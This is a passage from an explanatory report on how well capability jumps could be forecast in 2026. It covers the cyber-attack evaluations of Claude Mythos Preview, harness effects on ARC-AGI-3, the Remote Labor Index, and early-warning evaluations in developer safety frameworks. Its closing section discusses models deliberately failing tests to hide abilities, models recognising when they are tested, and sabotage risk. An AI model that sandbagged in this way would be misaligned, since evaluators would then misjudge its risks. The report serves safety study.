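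| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after 15 steps | Randomness of answers before (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 67.2% | 77.1% | 1.19 |
| R-Zero | 71.7% | 71.3% | 3.39 |
| SPIRAL | Not given | 78.7% | 0.07 |

Here the model with the least varied answers did best. But *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who link too little variety to poor results and recommend screening checkpoints for it before reinforcement learning. Variety may help up to a point, or its effect may depend on the kind of training, so developers can't yet use it as a simple warning sign.

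Forecasts for individual problems are even weaker. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tried to predict which problems a model would do better on after a new round of training. For two base models, the best signal available before any training had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.16 with the actual gains. The gains of another version of the same base model that had already been through such training were better predictors, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.28. A developer training a new base model for the first time doesn't have such a version.

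## The capability jumps of 2026 and the forecasts made before them

Several commercial models' scores on public tests rose sharply in 2026, and for some of these jumps forecasters had recorded their expectations beforehand. A jump might have occurred because the developer completed an enabling change in the model or the software around it, because the model had more resources, such as a larger size or more computation per attempt, or because the test itself changed. Outsiders cannot rerun the training, so they must judge mostly from published scores. The scores support different explanations in the three cases below.

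### Claude Mythos Preview and simulated attacks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. To see how unusual the model was, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The index had risen in roughly a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview's score was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

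Most of these tests measure whether a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about. The evidence of a jump is weaker for finding unknown flaws, which is a separate skill. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, which could explain much of the increase. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In the heavily checked curl library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, although Epoch AI credits the model with fewer false alarms in general and better judgement of which flaws matter.

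The tests available in April showed the jump in exploitation ability poorly. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on several of them, so the two models looked alike. The gap between them became clear only with newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Some early comparisons had also used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

In November 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over five months, task length would grow by about 54% at the first rate and about 109% at the second. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether a new trend had begun.

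### Counting the steps of an attack

AISI also measured partial progress through The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. The average number of completed steps rose less abruptly, from 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, to 22 for Mythos Preview.

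Epoch AI took its scores for models up to Opus 4.6 from an earlier AISI paper, so a forecaster could have used the step counts before AISI reported on Mythos Preview. If a model has the same chance of completing each step and stops at its first failure, an average of 16 steps implies about a 95% chance per step and a 22% chance of completing all 32. An average of 22 steps implies about 98% and 46%. The models actually completed all the steps in 0 of 10 and 3 of 10 attempts, so this calculation is too optimistic, probably because some steps are much harder than others. It would still have been a better guide than the number of complete attacks. A forecaster who knew that Opus 4.6 was getting halfway on average should not have been very surprised when a successor completed all 32 steps.

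However, the step count would not have given the date or shown that the next model would be so far ahead of the trend. The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, two equally good versions could easily differ by that much by chance.

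Test results also depend on how much computation a model is allowed to use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and models kept getting further as they used more of them. The estimates of doubling times had used a limit of 2.5 million, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reanalyses results from the same simulated attack, grouping its 32 steps into nine milestones to measure how far each attempt gets at each token budget. Plotting progress against budget can give an early signal of later gains, because if a model passes a milestone only with a very large budget, its successor may well pass it with a smaller one.

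More resources probably explain part of the jump in exploitation as well. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Mythos Preview is roughly on trend after allowing for its larger size and the time since earlier models. But he regards developers' regained ability to make models bigger as a break in the trend. On this account, the enabling change was in how the company trains models, where no benchmark would detect it.

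A specific change inside the model is also possible, but only Anthropic has the checkpoints needed to look for one. AISI sees hacking skill as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Similar models soon arrived from other developers, which fits that view. By September, OpenAI had reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench in *GPT-6 Astra*.

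### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but the leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similarly low scores for two slightly later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

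A model needs a harness to play such a game. The harness is a program that shows the model the current state of the game, carries out the action it chooses and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. A change to the harness can therefore be the enabling change, even if the model's weights stay the same. If the harness deletes what the model has worked out, the model has to start again at every move, and an ability to learn the rules over many moves will hardly affect the score.

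OpenAI found this problem in July, after ARC Prize had studied 160 recorded games and the reasoning behind them. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest part of the game record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model needed a sixth as much output.

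In September, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher with both kinds of harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists its scores at several levels of reasoning effort and the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
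| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The better results cost less, so more computation during the test can't explain the difference between the columns. Extra effort helped a lot on the standard harness, but when the model's reasoning was preserved, it did almost perfectly even at low effort. The main obstacle had therefore been that the model lost track of what it had learned.

The harness doesn't explain the whole jump either. On the leaderboard, which uses the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, so moving to GPT-6 Astra added 55 points without better memory. Even with the improved settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% on the public games. The two models' gains from the harness are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI used the public games and ARC Prize used a semi-private set, but the results show that both the model and the harness mattered.

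Strands Agents reported a larger effect. Its *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. The result comes from the harness's developers, who also have an interest in showing that harnesses matter.

Keeping the reasoning also changes what the test measures. With the standard harness, a model has to choose what to write in its notes, and ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should manage under those conditions. The adapted harness measures how well the model plays when it uses the memory its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The gap between them persisted in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets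 Dumb*.

### Could anyone have forecast the ARC-AGI-3 scores?

ARC Prize's one explicit prediction was that even a model that solved the games would need far more moves than a person, because it would have to explore more. Instead, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as nearly binary, in that a leading model plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands how a game works. That would make a jump harder to foresee, since a model that has almost understood a game may score little better than one that doesn't understand it at all.

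The low scores did contain some information. On the standard harness, OpenAI's models went from 0.43% to 7.8% to 62.7%, and the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) rose about twentyfold each time. A forecaster who had extended the first rise to the next generation would have predicted 62.4%, almost exactly right. But this calculation uses hindsight and only three scores, and the same rule would have predicted about 97% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3%. The rule may have failed because GPT-6.2 was a smaller update, but a forecaster would have had to know that in advance.

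Reading the recorded games was more useful, because it showed OpenAI what caused many of the failures and led it to test a fix. Anyone who saw the July result had good reason to expect much higher scores from the next model, at least with its reasoning preserved. OpenAI did not report the same comparison for GPT-5.5, so we can't tell whether it already had substantial ability when scores were near zero in the spring.

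### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including design, architecture and video animation, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An agent passes a project only if its work is at least as good as a professional's. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects.

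The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores up to the summer of 2026. The last two rows come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), released on 9 November.

| Agent | Share of projects passed | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
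| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Whether a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year counts as a jump depends on the trend we compare it with. Suppose a forecaster had known only the 2.5% launch score and the 15.8% that Fable 5 reached about eight months later. A straight line through those two points gives about 23% for November. The forecast is 35% if the odds keep growing at the same rate, and 43% if the score keeps doubling at the same pace. The actual 41.3% lies between the last two forecasts, so it was not a departure from those trends.

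An earlier forecast would have done worse. If we date Opus 4.6's score to its release in February and fit a constant doubling time to that score and the launch score, we get about 18% for November. The two scores differ by only four projects, so a few lucky passes could have changed the forecast a lot. Any forecast made while scores are near zero has this problem, because the estimated growth rate depends most on the first few successes, which are also the least reliable.

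The gap between Fable 5.2 and the other November models also has a precedent. Fable 5 passed 1.9 times as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the summer, and Fable 5.2 passed about twice as many as Opus 5.5 in November. Both lines of models improved quickly, but the ratio between them barely changed. This suggests a lasting difference between the lines, perhaps in size, rather than a new ability that Fable acquired in the autumn.

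Better tools also account for some of the rise. The Center for AI Safety tested the summer's models with stronger agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use programs and check its work. Without results for the new models on the old scaffolding, nobody can say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffolding. ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence on this question because ARC Prize tested the same model under two conditions.

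The automation rate is also an all-or-nothing score, so the published pass rates don't show how close the rejected projects came to passing. A count of defects per project, like AISI's count of steps, could have shown this even when only six of 240 projects were passing.

### How trend forecasts treat a jump

When a model scores well above a trend line, a forecaster has to judge whether the excess will fade, stay the same or grow, and the score alone fits all three outcomes equally well. Suppose an index normally rises one point a month and the newest model is seven points above the line. If the excess is temporary, the index will be 12 points above today's trend value in a year. If the jump was real but will not be repeated, the index will be 19 points above that value. If the jump was real and the trend also becomes twice as steep, it will be 31 points above.

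Progress on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities became about twice as fast after 2024, and forecasters had to choose between extrapolating the old rate and the new one. Benjamin Todd, who scored a range of published forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), had often forecast a rate halfway between the two, which was too low. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also attributes low forecasts to treating logarithmic progress as linear. On a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The same mistake would have produced the straight-line forecast for the Remote Labor Index.

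In 2025, it seemed reasonable to be cautious about predicting capability jumps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several much larger models without producing any very large jump. Progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, measured by the length of software tasks that models could complete.

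### The forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its forecasts repeatedly during the year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. On 2 April, five days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts changed little in August, then moved sharply earlier in November.

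The November change came mainly from a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of an effect that large by November below 4%.

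They then tried several ways of forecasting when AI could replace a company's best human researchers.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
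| Keep only simulated histories that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The last method starts from the group's existing model, which simulates many histories under different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues discarded the histories that did not match METR's estimate and took the median date of the rest. When they also required AI to have sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later, because progress in the remaining histories tended to accelerate more slowly. They all now expect this kind of AI to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

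Filtering a model in this way is reasonable if one of its histories is roughly right. But the observed acceleration was very unlikely under the model, which suggests that the model may be missing something. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error and reached no strong conclusion. The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them extrapolate from the same company's recent record.

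In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers, to try to track something closer to the cause of capability gains than benchmark scores. If hidden enabling changes explain sudden gains, this is the kind of intermediate quantity worth watching. The method made the forecasters somewhat more confident in their dates, but it did not lead them to expect the acceleration that METR reported in November.

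### Three readings of the same acceleration

The cause of the acceleration at Anthropic is also in dispute. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the general speed-up of 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. The pace of Anthropic's progress doubled only in late 2025. Each company sped up once and by a similar amount, so both speed-ups may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted effectively about a year after OpenAI. If so, the enabling change is already complete and gives no reason to expect the pace to keep rising. The similar size of the two speed-ups is some evidence for this explanation, but the data are sparse and other causes could produce the same pattern.

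*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that the points fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. On this reading, a larger model caused part of the apparent acceleration, and AI assistance may have caused the rest. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI assistance. If METR is right, each improvement could speed up the next.

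Deciding between these readings would require records of how much computation went into each model, how much of that was used for reinforcement learning, and what Anthropic's researchers could have done without AI. METR had unusual access to the company but could publish only part of what it saw. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, wrote about the public version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) without having seen the full report.

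Evidence from other companies casts doubt on the trend forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths that such trends imply with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the trend estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks AI completed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. This gap is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark trend as a forecast of useful work. It is less directly relevant to METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, because AI could speed up research by doing many short tasks without completing any long project alone.

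## Early-warning evaluations in AI developers' safety frameworks

An early-warning evaluation is a test meant to give a positive result before a model has a complete dangerous ability, while its developer can still act. Developers have good reason to test early because safeguards against such an ability take time to build. They can test a model before it is finished, whereas outside forecasters usually see its scores only afterward.

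Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that developers need to identify dangerous abilities, such as hacking or manipulation, to make responsible decisions about training, deployment and security. Later that year, Anthropic published the first framework that tied such decisions to what its models can do. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that each company names thresholds, meaning abilities that would pose severe risk without new safeguards, and says when it would halt deployment. Such commitments rely on accurate evaluations, as Open Philanthropy points out.

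### Four kinds of test

The most direct way to test whether a model can attack a company network from start to finish is to let it attempt the whole attack in a simulation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a similar test for threats that involve people, in which novices work through the core steps of a simulated biological attack with and without a model's help. A positive result on a whole-task test like these is easy to interpret, but by then the model already has the capability that the developer wanted to be warned about.

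The developer can also test the parts of the task, as AISI did when it counted the steps models completed in its simulated attack. Such a count can give an earlier warning, unless one step is much harder than the rest.

A prerequisite test checks for an enabling condition, which is something the attack requires but that also has other uses. One example is the ability to keep track of what the model has learned over hundreds of actions. This kind of test can give the longest warning, but a model may meet the condition and never become able to carry out the attack.

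Finally, the developer can train a copy of the model briefly on the task and measure how quickly it improves. Biologists did something similar when they gave bacteria only citrate to feed on, and fine-tuning has made gains appear earlier in language models. The test works even if nobody knows the task's prerequisites. It also imitates what a thief could do with stolen weights. But it may produce a dangerous model that the developer then has to protect, and if the model doesn't improve, the reason may only be that the training settings were poor.

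### What the frameworks require

Anthropic's earliest rules came close to a complete early-warning system. They used effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer triples its computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. The rules also covered elicitation, the effort to draw out what a model can do.

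Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the changes to these rules up to the July 2026 version. The last column of the table comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, October 2024 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
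| Timing of assessments | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, or every three months | Every fourfold rise, or after six months of improvements since training | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses of much more capable or riskier models | Before deployment, and at other stages where useful |
| Margin below the threshold | Sixfold effective compute | Informal estimates of the effect of further progress | No fixed margin | Unspecified "appropriate safety margins" |
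| Elicitation | 1% of compute | Match the effort expected from attackers | No fixed amount | Treat the result of a single round as a lower bound |

Other developers also used numerical triggers for testing at first. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It called tests designed to leave a margin between rounds of testing "early warning evaluations".

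Anthropic set its sixfold margin larger than its fourfold testing interval so that a model could not cross the threshold between tests. But in a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. That assumption fails when a gain is sudden, which is when a margin matters most.

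The review also found that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic had completed its latest round of tests three days late and concluded that a three-month interval encouraged rushed work. The longer interval allowed better tests but also gave abilities more time to develop unnoticed.

In 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own into a checkpoint. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to further tests and faster work on safeguards, but would not automatically require those safeguards. This was a good use of early warning because a false alarm would waste fairly little effort.

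Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite moved further away from fixed rules. The company now says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and publishes its reasoning about the risks instead. GovAI prefers this honesty to commitments a company won't keep. But outsiders can no longer compare a measured margin with a promised one.

OpenAI relies on proxies, tests whose scores roughly indicate whether a model might have reached a new level of risk. A low score can help rule this out. Because a high score does not prove it, OpenAI also uses expert testing and other evidence. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a risk threshold when it could not rule this out. This is a sensible default for early warning because it leads to more protection when the evidence is uncertain.

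Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is harder to use as a warning. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if AI progress reached twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of AI, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Confirming that the rate has doubled takes time. METR's November estimate for Anthropic ranged from well below the threshold to well above it. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be useful.

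### Reviews before a model's internal use

A test before public release may come too late if the danger starts inside the company, where staff use new models to write code and train successors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI confines models to isolated environments during research, and when staff use them, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely.

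Some checks apply even earlier, while a model is still in development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards at that stage for a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might meet that threshold for hacking. The evidence came before the model's release, but it concerned an ability the model might already have, so it was not a warning based on a precursor.

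In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before reinforcement learning continues on any leading model. A check is useful at this point because a base model's scores can fail to show that it could gain a lot from reinforcement learning.

Anthropic also reviews models before internal use. In late November it was limiting staff use of a new model while it improved monitoring, and it planned to try waiting two weeks before using new leading models to train others, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

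### Why training compute is a weak trigger

Developers can estimate computing power before training begins, which makes it an attractive trigger for tests. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan also discloses that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

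Anthropic described 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute as a starting point for regulation when it supported California's SB 53. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish now says that this threshold alone could miss capable models, and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

A lower cut-off helps only for a while. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in just over two years. The largest models may still exceed 10²⁶. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its Mythos and Fable models having used more. A compute rule can therefore still identify some of the developers that should test, but it is a poor guide to when.

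Effective compute accounts for better algorithms in principle, but a developer still has to measure the improvement. Pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting unseen text before reinforcement learning, could also trigger a new round of tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits, based partly on this loss, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

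Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss, measured on its own code, had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. A fall of about 0.011, which took six months at the old rate, takes about 26 days at the new one. If a developer tests its models at fixed intervals, far more progress can therefore occur between tests than the schedule's designers expected.

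Kaplan objects that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly.

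None of these measures would have detected the change to OpenAI's software settings that almost tripled a model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, because it involved no training. Developers would be safer testing again after whichever comes first: a set rise in effective compute, a set fall in loss, a large round of reinforcement learning, a major change in tools, or a fixed period of time.

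### Whether a warning comes in time

The lead is the time between the appearance of a precursor and the completion of the dangerous ability. In the worst case, the precursor appears just after a test, and the developer has to wait a full interval for the next one. It then needs time to analyse the results and more time to prepare safeguards. A warning is certain to come in time only if

testing interval + analysis time + response time ≤ lead

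Anthropic's rules and recent decisions suggest realistic numbers. Its Risk Reports appear every three to six months (about 13 to 26 weeks), and their information can be up to 30 days old at publication, so we can allow four weeks for analysis. We can use six weeks as the response time, because Anthropic delayed a release by that long in November 2026 to strengthen safeguards. These numbers are only an illustration, because Anthropic also assesses models between reports.

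If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any time between tests, and the test always detects it, the chance that the safeguards are ready in time is (lead − 10 weeks) / testing interval, capped between 0% and 100%.

| Lead | Test every 26 weeks | Test every 13 weeks | Test every 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 8% | 15% | 50% |
| 16 weeks | 23% | 46% | 100% |
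| 24 weeks | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| 36 weeks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a lead of eight weeks, more frequent tests do not help, because analysis and response alone take ten. Preparing safeguards in advance would help by shortening the response. If this cut the ten weeks to four, the chance of responding in time would rise to 31% with tests every 13 weeks and 100% with tests every four weeks.

Faster progress shortens the lead. If the pace of progress doubled, a 16-week lead would shrink to eight weeks, and monthly tests that had always given enough warning would never do so.

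The same thing happens with Anthropic's original margin. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in an example in the current policy. It takes about 33 weeks to grow fourfold, which prompts a test, and 42 weeks to grow sixfold, which uses up the margin. In the worst case, this leaves a little under ten weeks between the two points. If the pace of progress doubles, which the policy equates with 81-fold growth a year, the gap is less than five weeks, which is shorter than the six-week delay even before allowing any time for analysis.

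A developer that pauses training when an early-warning evaluation is triggered can prepare safeguards during the pause, so the warning only has to come early enough to cover the interval between tests and the time needed to analyze the results. But during the pause, users can still find better prompts or tools for a model that is already public, and other developers can continue their work.

The lead, meaning how much warning developers get before an ability appears, is the least certain number in these calculations. Howe found that even for copying in small networks, the lead more than doubled when the learning rate halved. Developers can calculate how much warning they need, but they don't know how much they will get because they have no comparable measurements for dangerous abilities in large models.

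### What a missing prerequisite can prove

The absence of a prerequisite rules out an ability only if the prerequisite is strictly necessary, and developers seldom know that it is. Evolving programs did not need any particular simpler function to reach the logic function EQU. Language models began learning from examples at about the usual time even when their ability to copy remained weak. Testing for a single precursor would have missed both of these routes.

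Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 10%. A prerequisite test would produce a negative result for 70% of models without the ability. It would also do so for 20% of models with it, because they use another route or because the testers fail to draw out the prerequisite. After a negative result, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 3%

The negative result is reassuring, but it would rule out the ability only if the prerequisite were strictly necessary and the test never missed it. If the result were positive, the chance that the model has the ability would rise, but only to 23%.

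Developers can strengthen the argument by looking for a prerequisite that all known routes to the ability share. Keeping track of a long task is probably a better choice than knowing one hacking technique. Developers can also remove the suspected prerequisite from a model that has the ability and see whether the ability disappears, though this shows only that the tested model depends on that prerequisite. The test has to include any tools the model can use, because a tool such as external memory can make up for a weakness in the model.

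A negative result also goes out of date. In public language models, copying can appear between one saved checkpoint and the next. Even if a missing prerequisite proves that a model lacks an ability today, it gives no assurance about the next round of training unless the developer knows how long the remaining steps will take.

### False alarms and unknown abilities

Many prerequisites of dangerous abilities are useful for ordinary work, so developers will add them deliberately. An alarm based on one of them may go off for every new model, as Howe's alarm for copying did in networks where the precursor had another use. Requiring a weak sign of the ability as well can reduce false alarms, but it leaves less time to respond. Developers can instead keep the early alarm and respond to it with more tests and preparation rather than an immediate halt, as with Anthropic's checkpoint.

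As models improve, they meet more of the listed prerequisites, so developers have fewer missing ones to cite as evidence that a model is safe. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage instead of relying on that judgement alone. Under Anthropic's current policy, an early argument that a model won't carry out sabotage may rest mainly on what the model cannot do, but later ones will probably also need monitoring and evidence about how the model tends to behave.

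The tests are also becoming too easy. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify deployment partly by pointing to an upper limit on a model's risk. A test can't establish that limit if the model gets nearly everything right. The essay suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. Those tests would be harder, but failure on an open mathematics problem is little evidence of whether a model can attack a network.

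A model might also fail a test deliberately and so appear to lack a prerequisite. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Brief training on correct answers could expose some hidden abilities, but continued failure would not rule them out.

The report also acknowledges that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale". No one can list the precursors of an ability that nobody has thought of. Developers can still watch for unexplained gains on a wide range of tasks, release models in stages and monitor how people use them. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access similar to that of its employees, which may help because the evaluators could think of tests that the company has not. These measures would mostly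 detect a new ability after it appears, so their value depends on how quickly the developer can restrict the model.
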